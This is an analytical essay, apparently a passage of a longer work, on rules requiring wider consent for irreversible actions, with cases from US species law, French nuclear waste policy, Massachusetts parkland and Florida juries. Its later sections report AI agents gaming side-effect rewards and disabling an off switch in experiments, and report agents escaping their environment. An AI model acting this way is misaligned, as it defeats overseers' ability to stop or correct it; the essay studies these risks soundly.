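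The researchers tested the approximate rule on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members have 28 days to vote on software changes and spending. They chose the rule's settings using the earlier half of the referendums and applied them to the later half. With a 2 percent tolerance for error, the rule would have saved a median of 15 days, and 1.7 percent of its decisions would have differed from the majority at the deadline. With a 1 percent tolerance, it would have saved 11.5 days. The rule could have avoided every difference only by always waiting until the deadline.

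Under this rule, wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks count as equally bad, and the side that leads at the deadline wins, however narrowly. For an irreversible action, a group could require a larger lead to approve early than to reject early. It could also refuse the action if approval leads only narrowly at the deadline, unless the opportunity would then disappear and missing it would be about as bad as a wrongful approval.

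## Where do such rules already exist, and how have they worked?

Several governments already require wider agreement before actions that are hard or impossible to undo. In the United States, a federal project that would probably wipe out a species normally needs five votes from a committee of seven. In France, only parliament can authorize the final closure of a deep repository for nuclear waste. In Massachusetts, a public park can become a parking lot only if two-thirds of each legislative chamber agree. Most American states with the death penalty require all twelve jurors to agree before a court can impose it.

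These cases show whether people can run a tiered consent rule and how they get around one, but they show much less about how such a rule would work if human survival were at stake. A state that loses a species or executes an innocent person cannot undo the harm, but it survives and can change its rules afterward. Some of the rules also use a rough proxy for irreversibility, such as whether land changes owners.

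| Rule | Who decides in ordinary cases | Who must agree in the higher tier | Refusals that stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US endangered species law | One agency, after consulting wildlife officials | 5 of 7 committee members | 3 |
| French nuclear waste law | The government, by decree | A majority in parliament | Half of the votes |
| Massachusetts protected land | A simple majority, as for other laws | Two-thirds of each chamber | Just over a third of either chamber |
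| Death sentence in most states that have it | A judge, for most other crimes | 12 of 12 jurors | 1 |
| Death sentence in Florida since 2023 | A judge, for most other crimes | 8 of 12 jurors | 5 |

### Five votes to risk an extinction

The US Endangered Species Act comes closest of these laws to a tiered consent rule. The legal text in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* requires a federal agency to make sure that any project it carries out, funds or licenses is unlikely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. The agency consults the government's wildlife or fisheries service and can go ahead on its own authority if the service finds no such danger. Otherwise, the service must suggest changes that would avoid the harm.

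Congress created the Endangered Species Committee in 1978 for cases where no workable change to a project exists. Six of its seven members are senior federal officials, including the secretaries of the interior and agriculture and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The president appoints the seventh from the affected state. At least five members must vote in person for an exemption. They must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would conserve the species, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation. They must also order measures to limit the harm, at the applicant's expense.

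During the consultation, the agency and the applicant also may not make an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out the alternatives. If either does, the committee cannot grant the exemption in the normal way. This condition prevents builders from doing so much work before the vote that they can argue stopping would waste the money.

The procedure also leaves time to learn. The interior secretary or the commerce secretary, depending on the species, has 20 days to check an application and another 140 to hold a hearing and report. The committee then has 30 days to vote, for a total of up to 190 days unless the secretary and the applicant agree on a longer period.

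Once the committee grants an exemption, however, the exemption is permanent unless the secretary later finds that it would cause the extinction of a species nobody had considered beforehand and the committee then decides to end it. Unlike Weitzman's geoengineering proposal, the act has no rule that would let a minority of the voters halt a project that turns out to be more harmful than expected.

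### What the committee stopped and let through

Few projects ever reached the committee. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the latest exemption, cites a Congressional Research Service count showing that applicants sought only six exemptions and obtained two in the more than four decades up to 2017. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee*, agencies resolve most conflicts earlier, through planning, consultation and measures to reduce the harm. The rule may therefore have had an effect even without many votes, because the prospect of a difficult vote may have persuaded many agencies to change their projects, although the count of exemptions cannot show how many.

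Soon after its creation, the committee refused an exemption for the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. In 1979 it allowed the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on condition that the builders set up a trust fund to protect whooping crane habitat. Later that year, Congress passed a law exempting the Tellico Dam, and the builders finished it. Congress had created the five-vote threshold through ordinary legislation, so it could set the threshold aside in the same way.

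In the next case, the federal Bureau of Land Management wanted to hold 44 timber sales in Oregon that would affect the northern spotted owl. An administrative law judge heard evidence for about three weeks in January 1992, and public hearings followed in February. The committee then checked each sale against the legal conditions and dropped any that failed one of them. NRDC reports that the committee dropped 31 sales and exempted 13, and required the bureau to pay for measures to reduce the harm.

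The government withdrew the exemption for even those 13 sales after a lawsuit, according to Grist's *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it has the power to decide whether a species survives. By 2026 it had met only three times, and according to Michigan Public's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026), only one exemption had ever taken effect.

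On this record, requiring a supermajority for actions that may cause extinction looks workable. The rule allowed a dam with safeguards, blocked most of the timber sales, and did not halt government business. But there are only three cases, and Congress and the courts determined the final outcome in two of them.

### One official instead of five votes

The act also requires the committee to grant any exemption that the secretary of defense finds necessary for national security. No defense secretary used this clause for more than 47 years. On March 13, 2026, Pete Hegseth told the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that national security required an exemption for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on March 31, for the first time since 1992.

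Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) report in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* that the exemption covers all oil and gas activity in the Gulf's federal waters, whereas earlier exemptions covered specific projects. All six federal members voted for it and said the law left them no discretion. Nobody represented an affected state. According to NRDC, the meeting lasted 17 minutes.

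The species most at risk is the Rice's whale. Scientists estimate that about 51 remain, all in the Gulf, and have warned that losing even one more could push the species toward extinction. In 2025, the government's fisheries service concluded that the oil and gas program was likely to jeopardize the whale's survival, mainly because ships might hit the animals. It also identified ways for the program to continue, such as tracking the whales so ships could avoid them. To approve an ordinary application, the committee would have had to find that no reasonable alternative existed, so such an application would probably have failed.

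Hegseth argued that the United States needed a secure domestic energy supply during its war with Iran, and that lawsuits by environmental groups threatened it. The Gulf provides almost 15 percent of the country's crude oil (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). An emergency clause can be reasonable if waiting for a vote would itself cause irreversible harm, as it might in a war. But the evidence that waiting would cause such harm was weak in this case. NRDC points out that American oil and gas production reached a record in 2025, while the protections were in force.

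Under the clause, one official who was not on the committee could make a decision that otherwise required five votes. When a rule offers several routes to approval, it is only as strict as the easiest one. The clause had gone unused for a long time, but that offered little protection once an official saw a reason to use it. Emergency clauses are also most likely to be used when the stakes are high, which is when a careful vote would matter most.

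The exemption's practical effect remained unclear for months. Stevenson (2026) reports in *What 'God Squad' exemption?* that in April the fisheries service said federal drilling regulations still protected endangered species in the Gulf. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond suggested in *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* that companies might want to wait for the outcome of the lawsuits before relying on the exemption. NRDC asked a court in Washington to cancel the exemption, arguing that Hegseth's finding lacked evidence and exceeded his authority.

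Before the exemption, environmental groups had sued in Maryland for a stricter analysis of how drilling affects endangered species. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case as moot in June 2026 because the exemption had removed the protections at issue. The challenge to the exemption itself was then still before the court in Washington.

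### Closing a nuclear waste site

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste deep underground at Cigéo, in the east of the country. The government can authorize construction by decree, but final closure requires an act of parliament under the law quoted by France's constitutional court (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). The construction permit must also set a minimum period during which the site has to remain reversible. Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, which reproduces part of a report by a commission on nuclear safety, gives this period as a hundred years.

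The higher tier here gives the decision to parliament rather than requiring a larger share of votes. An act needs only a simple majority, so a government that firmly controls parliament could close the site without persuading any of its opponents. It would still have to make its case in public, and a small group of officials could not decide alone. This protection is weaker than the five-of-seven rule for extinctions, but harder to bypass quietly.

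Reversibility was central to the court decision upholding the law on Cigéo, France's radioactive waste repository project. The environmental association Meuse Nature Environnement and other groups argued that the law violated the rights of future generations. Marolleau, in *Compliance of radioactive waste repository with the French Constitution*, explains that the Conseil constitutionnel rejected this challenge in October 2023. France must not prevent future generations from meeting their own needs and must preserve their freedom of choice, and the court concluded that the law does not infringe their rights.

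Whether the site would be reversible is less certain, partly because people define the word differently. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), by a working group of France's association of local nuclear information committees, quotes the legal definition. Reversibility is the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Global Chance (2024), a critical analysis of the application, applies a stricter test, whether people could remove all the waste packages after a political decision to do so. A site could give later generations many choices about the next stage and still fail that test for waste already underground.

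The commission raised a similar doubt in the extract that Bure en Retz reproduces, saying that reversibility seemed possible only during the very first decades of operation, although the law requires a hundred years. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement went further and called it technically unthinkable that anyone would ever recover the packages. The safety authority had given the project a broadly positive assessment, so experts do not agree on how serious the problem is. If the critics are right, though, burying the waste would become irreversible long before the last formal step, parliament's vote on closing the site.

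Parliament has never used this power, because the site does not exist yet. The national waste agency applied for permission to build it in January 2023. According to a hearing record from the 2025–26 session of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the safety authority and a scientific review commission had completed their opinions on the application. In June 2026 a deputy and a senator filed parliament's own evaluation, *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026). If the site stays open for at least a century, almost everyone who votes on building it will have died before the vote on closure.

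### Two-thirds to give up a park

Massachusetts voters added Article 97 to their state constitution in November 1972. It declares a right to clean air and water and to the natural and scenic qualities of the environment (DelBono, 2018, *Article 97*). Two-thirds of each legislative chamber must approve before anyone can dispose of land the government acquired for these purposes or use it for something else. The legislators vote by roll call, so the public can see who agreed.

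State policy requires additional votes for land that belongs to a town or city. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs asks the local conservation commission to agree unanimously that the community no longer needs the land. If the land is a park, the park commission must also be unanimous. A single local commissioner can therefore stop a project. Two-thirds of the town meeting or city council must then approve the plan before it goes to the state legislature.

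Article 97 does not mention irreversibility, but many of the changes of use it covers are permanent in practice, because a city is unlikely to tear down a school to restore the park beneath it. The article also covers transfers that do little lasting harm, such as giving a utility company the right to run a pipe under a field, so it is too broad in some cases as a tiered consent rule. Its advantage is that people can usually tell whether land has changed owners or uses, which is easier than judging whether the effects could be undone.

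Even this trigger led to disputes over which land the article covers. After the amendment passed, the state's House of Representatives sent several questions about it to Attorney General Quinn, who answered them in *Opinion of the Attorney General Regarding the Disposition of Public Lands*. Decades later, the city of Westfield tried to build an elementary school on a public playground without the two-thirds vote. The city had acquired the land because of unpaid taxes, not to make a park. In *Smith v. City of Westfield* (2017), the state's highest court ruled that Article 97 applied because the city had since dedicated the land as a park. Without that ruling, towns could have avoided the two-thirds vote for many parks because of how they first acquired them.

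A 2022 law then added requirements for conversions. Its purpose is to ensure "no net loss" of protected open space, according to the state's page *Article 97 & An Act Preserving Open Space in the Commonwealth*. Applicants must study alternatives and normally provide replacement land. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs' *Guidance on Public Lands Preservation Act Implementation* (2023) explains how they can request a waiver or change of this requirement.

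As compensation, replacement land can win over legislators who would otherwise refuse a project, and it reduces the loss if they approve the wrong one. It works well when one field is about as good as another, less well for an ancient forest, and not at all for an extinct species, which cannot be replaced.

### From twelve jurors to eight

The main reason to require more agreement before sentencing someone to death is that a state can release a wrongly convicted prisoner but cannot undo an execution. Florida is one of the few states that do not require jurors to be unanimous for a death sentence, and it has changed the threshold repeatedly in the past decade.

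In 2016, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Hurst v. Florida* that Florida's system for imposing death sentences was unconstitutional. As *Florida Supreme Court Affirms Non-Unanimous Death Sentences* (2026) recounts, the state legislature responded by requiring ten of twelve jurors to recommend death. The Florida Supreme Court then required unanimity, but in 2020 it suggested that the state could drop that requirement.

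In 2022, a Florida jury considered the sentence of Nikolas Cruz, who had killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. Nine of the twelve jurors favored death, so Cruz received a life sentence. Catholic News Agency's *Bishops condemn Florida's dropping of unanimous jury requirement* reports that the outcome angered the victims' families and accelerated the push to change the law. In 2023, Florida lowered the threshold to eight votes. Nine votes would also have been too few under the earlier ten-vote rule.

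Florida now has the country's lowest jury threshold for death sentences, according to WUSF's *Florida Supreme Court upholds death sentences by nonunanimous juries* (2025). The state's supreme court upheld the law in December 2025, in *Jackson* and *Hunt*. The ACLU of Florida's *Jackson v. Florida* reports that the group's lawyers asked the court in January 2026 to rehear the case.

Courts had to reopen some cases after *Hurst*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Marking a Decade Since Hurst v. Florida* reports that 17 percent of these resentencings ended in death under the unanimity rule and 33 percent under the eight-vote rule. Since the change to eight votes, juries have imposed life sentences in at least 12 of these cases and agreed unanimously on death in only one. Many of the new death sentences therefore probably would not have been imposed under the unanimity rule.

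The comparison is imperfect because the cases from before and after 2023 may have differed in their facts, and defendants can sometimes waive their right to a jury. Jurors may also behave differently under the new rule. Once eight agree, they no longer have to persuade the other four, who may have noticed something important. Groups that opposed the law made the related objection that it "silences Black voices" and leaves the result for prisoners awaiting a new sentence to chance (WUSF, 2024).

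Florida has also had more death row exonerations than any other state, according to the ACLU of Florida. This shows that people can be wrongly sentenced to death, but it is weak evidence about how many jurors should have to agree on the sentence. An exoneration usually means that the conviction was wrong, and Florida juries already had to be unanimous on guilt. In most of those cases, every juror had presumably believed the same false testimony or missed the same flaw in the evidence. Requiring unanimity on the sentence can still keep such a mistake from becoming irreversible if even one juror has enough doubt to refuse a death sentence.

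A death sentence can be reversed until the execution, which may be years later, so appeals have time to correct it. In the Death Penalty Information Center's data, juries or prosecutors later decided that 78 percent of prisoners once sentenced to death should receive a different sentence. A rule could reasonably also require fresh agreement just before the execution, when more evidence may be available. In Florida, the governor makes that last decision by signing the death warrant.

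The state's rule was also weakly protected, because a simple legislative majority could lower the jury threshold after one result that many people found unbearable. A threshold that is easy to lower is least secure after it has blocked something popular. Massachusetts legislators cannot lower Article 97's threshold this way because it is part of the state constitution.

### Approval rules for AI agents

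Some AI companies now use a small version of the same idea for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on a computer by themselves, such as changing files or sending messages. One example is Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. *Executing Actions with Care*, a page on an unofficial website, reproduces instructions from the agent's code, including one to "consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions", where the blast radius is how far the damage could spread.

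Under these instructions, the agent can generally edit files and run tests without asking. If an action is hard to reverse, affects shared systems, or is otherwise risky, the agent should "check with the user before proceeding". The stated reason is that pausing to ask has little downside. Anthropic did not publish this copy and may have changed the wording since. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company did publish, similarly asks the model to be especially careful about destructive actions, and advises that the moment just before one is usually the best time to pause for human confirmation. When waiting would cause a long delay, the model should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices reversible.

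Of the rules in this section, these instructions are closest in structure to a tiered consent rule, but their higher tier requires only one approval. If a user tells the agent to delete a database that fifty colleagues rely on, the user's consent satisfies the rule even if all fifty would object. Most of the dangers of unilateral action remain, although it is now the user, not the agent, who acts alone.

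The agent also has to identify which of its actions need approval. Under the Endangered Species Act, a separate wildlife service judges whether a project would jeopardize a species. A programming agent that mistakenly treats a file as backed up may delete the only copy without approval, and the user would find out only afterward.

Approval becomes less meaningful as the number of requests grows. A person supervising one agent can read each request carefully, but if a hundred agents each ask ten times a day, that person faces a thousand decisions and may start approving requests unread or permitting whole categories of action in advance. Approval rules for agents therefore have to be limited to the few actions that warrant them. They also work better when the agent is technically unable to act without approval. For example, an agent without the database password cannot delete the database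 by mistake.

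## Who decides whether an action is irreversible?

Whoever sorts actions into tiers also decides how much agreement each action needs. A tiered consent rule assumes that people can agree more easily on whether they could undo an action than on whether they should take it. This is usually true of deleting a file, but for larger actions it depends on what "undo" means and who judges whether it is possible.

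### Three definitions

An action can count as irreversible because nobody can physically undo it, because undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay, or because it destroys something that nothing else can replace. These definitions often agree, for instance about the extinction of a species, but they can also sort the same action differently:

| Action | Physically impossible to undo? | Too expensive to undo? | Impossible to replace what is lost? |
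|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an egg for an omelette | Yes | Yes, at any price | No, another egg will do |
| Damming the North Sea | No, people could breach the dams | Probably, after some decades | Yes, if its marine life is unique |
| Destroying the Eiffel Tower | No, people could rebuild it | No | Yes, for those who value the original |

*Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) uses a real proposal to enclose the North Sea with two dams as a test case. One dam would run from France to England and the other from Scotland to Norway. They would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas and turn the North Sea into a lake that would gradually become fresh water. Later generations could let the sea back in, but hardly anyone would accept the consequences if the ocean had risen several meters by then and millions of people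 still lived behind the dams.

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, use the example of the Eiffel Tower. A copy could do everything the tower does, yet people may value the original for itself. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats substitutability as depending on how much weight people give to a thing's identity and how much to its function. Compensation differs from substitution. Pols and Romijn cite an example from Humphrey (2001), in *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics*, in which a loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water but is no substitute for it.

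Whether an action counts as irreversible also depends on whose point of view the assessor takes. Pols and Romijn call a change irreversible for a particular party if its effects will last at least as long as that party does, the party cannot acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something without an equivalent. Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on farmland. The country will get the land back, but only after the farmers who used it have died. If a tiered consent rule were based only on whether the government could reverse the leases, they would fall in the lower tier.

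Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 articles that made substantial use of these terms, about three quarters of which didn't define them. Some authors meant that reversal was impossible under any circumstances, and others only that it would take too long to matter to people. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential climate studies distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that reversed itself after 500 years would be permanent on the political scale but temporary on the ethical one. A rule therefore needs to state a period and an affected party before anyone applies it to a case.

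### Is every action irreversible?

Taken literally, "irreversible" applies either to every action or to none. Sunstein remarks that even playing tennis for an afternoon instead of working is irreversible in a strict sense, because lost time never comes back. Pols and Romijn raise the opposite problem, that people could in principle undo any change if they had unlimited time, energy and resources.

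A better test is which valuable options an action removes. *Irreversible Losses* (Spiekermann, 2019) compares losing the Great Barrier Reef with filling in a local pond. Both may be equally irreversible, but the reef matters far more. Spiekermann also argues that not knowing what future generations will value is a reason to avoid narrowing their choices. An afternoon spent on tennis instead of work hardly narrows anyone's choices, because the player can work tomorrow.

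This reply makes the concept usable, but deciding which actions count as irreversible then depends on values again. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. The legal scholar J. B. Ruhl complains in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* (2007) that people use the word as if it always meant something bad. He writes that in the study of complex systems the word is neutral and describes how hard it would be to return a system to roughly its earlier course.

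A weaker form of the rule's assumption still holds. People who disagree about whether a port is worth building may still agree that losing a reef would be serious, because they can judge that loss without weighing it against the port's benefits. But sometimes people disagree about the loss itself. Someone who thinks of an AI model as a tool would consider it trivial to delete the last copy, while someone who thinks the model may be conscious would consider it grave. In such cases, a dispute about the tier would be much the same as a dispute about the action.

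### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers tried to measure lost options without asking people to list everything that mattered. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reduced the agent's reward when it changed the world more than necessary.

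One simple penalty depends on whether the agent can still return the world to a comparison state, such as the room as it was. Its defect is that it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

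*d* = (1/*N*) · Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0), summed over all *N* states *x*.

Here *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the comparison state. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it cannot.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. An agent that can break vases but not repair them can reach all eight from the untouched room. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, and the penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. The measure thus distinguishes small losses from larger ones. But it counts reachable states and ignores their value, so breaking a cheap vase brings the same penalty as breaking a priceless one, and the third breakage adds only 1/8 although the first added 4/8. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving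 states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would improve the measure, but people would again have to say what matters.

The choice of comparison state mattered just as much. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. When the researchers compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. In another test, they rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a belt and compared the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

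Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and including the action's delayed effects, avoided both problems but has another weakness. In a moving car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so this measure would not penalize the driver for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A similar error could occur in a society that depends on an AI system. If switching the system off would be a disaster, almost any further expansion of it would look harmless by comparison.

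The measure also counts only what the agent itself can reach. In a test with an off switch, some agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for lost options, compared with never having acted. This is probably because disabling it removed none of the agent's own options, although it took away other people's important option of stopping the agent. A consent rule should protect other people's options.

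Krakovna and colleagues tested their method only in tiny simulated worlds, and acknowledged that its exact form was impractical in more complex ones. Turner and colleagues built on the first version of the work with a measure called attainable utility, which replaces the list of states with a set of goals and calculates how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. These early papers showed that counting lost options requires a comparison state, weights, and a decision about whose options to count, but they did not produce a tool that could classify a dam or a law.

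### Ways around the line

An actor who wants to avoid seeking wider agreement can split an irreversible action into steps that each look reversible or small. Suppose a rule requires wide agreement for any project that destroys more than 5 percent of the remaining forest. A company that clears 4 percent of what remains each year never needs that agreement, but after 50 years only 13 percent of the forest is left. Similarly, a ministry could let an AI system advise on benefit payments, then let it approve the easy cases, then let it approve all of them, and finally dismiss the staff who used to approve them.

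A commitment can become hard to reverse without anyone planning it. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) describes how the United States committed itself to burying high-level nuclear waste. It could have developed other methods, such as disposal under the seabed or transmutation, which converts long-lived waste into less persistent forms. But each investment in burial left the alternatives less developed and less attractive, until burial seemed the only realistic choice, even though hardly any repositories were operating.

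Actors can also promise a reversal that nobody has tested. Bergen ranks four responses to a technology's harm, from most to least like a real reversal. People can remove the source of the harm and let the system recover, remove it and rebuild what was lost, leave it in place but contain it, or compensate the victims. An actor who promises to "reverse any damage" may mean only containment or compensation. Outsiders may be unable to tell how good the promise is, and Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that they may never know whether a repair was sufficient.

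The hardest case is dependence, because the action may really be reversible when it begins. In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, it has become part of daily life and is hard to change. In Bergen's summary, Collingridge argued that the technologies more prone to this need extensive infrastructure, take a long time to build, come in very large units and require a lot of capital. Centralized decisions and concentrated expertise make the problem worse, because the people who know most about the technology also tend to favor it.

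Collingridge's dilemma is a serious problem for the lower tier of a tiered consent rule. This tier lets one actor start a reversible project because others can stop it if it goes badly, but they may lose that ability just as the bad results appear. If they do, learning about the results no longer has value, as in the example of the valley that the government had already developed.

But the dilemma describes a tendency, and people have sometimes overcome it. Nuclear power has nearly all the features that make a technology hard to change, yet its expansion in the United States had stopped by the end of the 1970s. Safety rules had raised costs, and new environmental laws had let opponents fight projects in court. France kept nuclear power but switched to a different type of reactor after influence shifted from its atomic energy commission to its electricity company. In both countries, someone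 outside the original program had enough power to challenge it. Neither change removed the waste that already existed.

### Remedies and their weak points

Reviewers can counter step-splitting by judging a whole program before its first step. The US National Environmental Policy Act partly does this. Sunstein writes that it requires federal agencies to discuss the irreversible commitments of resources a proposed action would involve, and that courts have insisted they do so before making those commitments. The act requires only discussion, not consent, but a tiered consent rule could require a vote at the same point.

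It is hard to decide where a program begins and ends. An actor can leave the later steps out of a plan if reviewers consider only what is in front of them. But if reviewers consider everything a step might lead to, even ordinary computer science counts as the first step toward every possible AI catastrophe, and nothing is left in the lower tier. A running total works better for losses that people can count. For example, breaking the three vases one at a time causes losses of 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8, which add up to the same 7/8 as breaking them together. But the total has to cover everyone who uses the same forest, or the company will divide the clearing among subsidiaries.

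The best way to support an untested promise that an action can be reversed is to demonstrate the reversal. Bergen's two conditions for a reversible technology, that people can stop its further use and can undo its bad effects, suggest what to demonstrate. The ministry could run its payments without the AI system for one week every year and correct the mistakes the system made that year. The exercise would also have to show that someone has the legal authority to switch back, since some acts that are practically possible to undo remain in place because nobody has the power to undo them.

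A week-long test without the system does not show that the ministry could manage a year, and a test that succeeded while the trained staff were still there is weak evidence that the ministry could manage after they retire. The two conditions can also conflict. Bergen points out that transmutation would deal with nuclear waste more thoroughly than burial, but it needs such expensive infrastructure that a country might find it at least as hard to abandon. Because a technology also needs some stability to work at all, Bergen concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable.

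Expiry dates address dependence by requiring a new decision for continued use. Pols and Romijn argue that policymakers should evaluate a law without an expiry date as they would any permanent change, even though a later government might repeal it. That would give actors a reason to ask for limited permissions. But an expiry date does not end the effects of what was permitted, and a 99-year term does not protect a farmer. Renewal can also become automatic. If the ministry has dismissed its staff by the time its permission expires, even those who regret the original decision will vote to renew it. An expiry date therefore works best together with a requirement to keep an alternative in working order, which Bergen also recommends for avoiding lock-in.

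Finally, the rule could put the burden of proof on the actor, so that an action belongs in the higher tier until the actor shows that others could undo it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists this reversal of the burden of proof among the interpretations of the precautionary principle. The reversal makes sense because the actor usually knows most about the project and has the strongest motive to hide problems. However, nobody can prove that a new technology will have no permanent effects, so the burden has to be limited to specific, serious effects that the reviewers name in advance. Even then, the rule favors large companies, which can pay for the studies, over small groups with good projects.

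### What threshold should the classifying body use?

Some body still has to judge the evidence, and it needs its own approval threshold. Wrongly calling an action reversible is the worse mistake, because one actor may then do permanent harm before anyone can object. An action wrongly called irreversible goes to a wider vote, which may still approve it. This suggests that a minority of the body should be able to send an action to the wider vote.

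How small a minority is a matter of numbers. Suppose 11 members each have a 70 percent chance of classifying an action correctly, independently of the others:

| Members needed to call an action irreversible | Irreversible actions wrongly put in the lower tier | Reversible actions wrongly put in the higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 6 | 8% | 8% |

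If one member's judgment that an action is irreversible is enough to require the wider vote, nearly every action goes there and unilateral initiative practically disappears. If a simple majority is required, one irreversible action in 12 avoids the wider vote. A threshold of four of 11 members may be a reasonable compromise if irreversible mistakes are very harmful, though it still delays many harmless projects. A larger body makes far fewer errors. With 101 equally able members and a threshold of 45, only about 0.1 percent of reversible actions go to the wider vote by mistake, and almost no irreversible ones avoid it. As with votes on the projects themselves, this advantage shrinks if the members all rely on the same mistaken study.

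Labeling an action "reversible" should require more agreement than labeling it "irreversible", because a mistaken "reversible" label is harder to correct. The body may be unable to correct that mistake once someone has acted on the label, whereas it can change a mistaken "irreversible" label later, for example after the actor has demonstrated a reversal. Applying the rule's own logic to the labels in this way also offers a way to stop what seems to be an endless regress, in which someone must decide how each classification decision is itself classified. This reasoning fails if the opportunity to act will soon disappear, so urgent cases would need a fast appeal.

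The calculation also assumes that members judge irreversibility honestly. A member who dislikes a project could call it irreversible to make it harder to approve, and a supporter could do the opposite. Keeping the classifying body separate from the voters, as the Endangered Species Act does, would reduce this temptation. The body should also publish its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. Because a reversible project can become irreversible once people depend on it, the body has to repeat its judgment while people can still stop the project.

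## Which irreversible actions after transformative AI have been singled out for special consent?

Writers on transformative AI have named several candidates that a body sorting actions into tiers could watch for: launching self-replicating space probes, dividing up the resources of space, handing control to AI systems that nobody can correct, altering human minds, and fixing values or rulers through AI-run institutions. Several of these may become possible at around the same time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI-driven research could bring many of the necessary technologies within years or decades, so the future could go quite suddenly from open to largely settled.

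### Space, control and minds

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. No later craft could catch up with them, though a radio message eventually could. If people change their minds a year after launching a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, their message reaches it 100 years after launch, and it works only if the probe is still following instructions. As with Thomas Austin's rabbits, one actor could change an enormous area by releasing a few.

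The first division of space resources could last because a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. If groups keep whatever they reach first, those most powerful when settlement begins will hold most of the resources indefinitely. An auction would favor whoever is richest at the time. Owners could trade later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a 2018 interview in which MacAskill considered giving everyone alive an equal share, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He expected a fairly good outcome, but worried that many owners would miss what is really valuable.

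The race could begin within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that an actor who captured the solar system's resources might gain a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could then dominate its rivals without fighting them. It suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, and restricting attempts to seize these resources in the meantime.

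Handing control to AI systems is irreversible if people can no longer correct or replace them, and this could happen by accident. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios also reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a worse possibility, in which agents beyond human control earn money and buy their own computing power. An escape like that would happen without anyone's consent, so a consent rule would have to apply earlier, to the decision to build or release the system.

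People could also hand over control on purpose. In the 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined a society telling obedient and very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have correct answers. He would rather have the systems supply arguments while people make the judgments, at least for a very long time.

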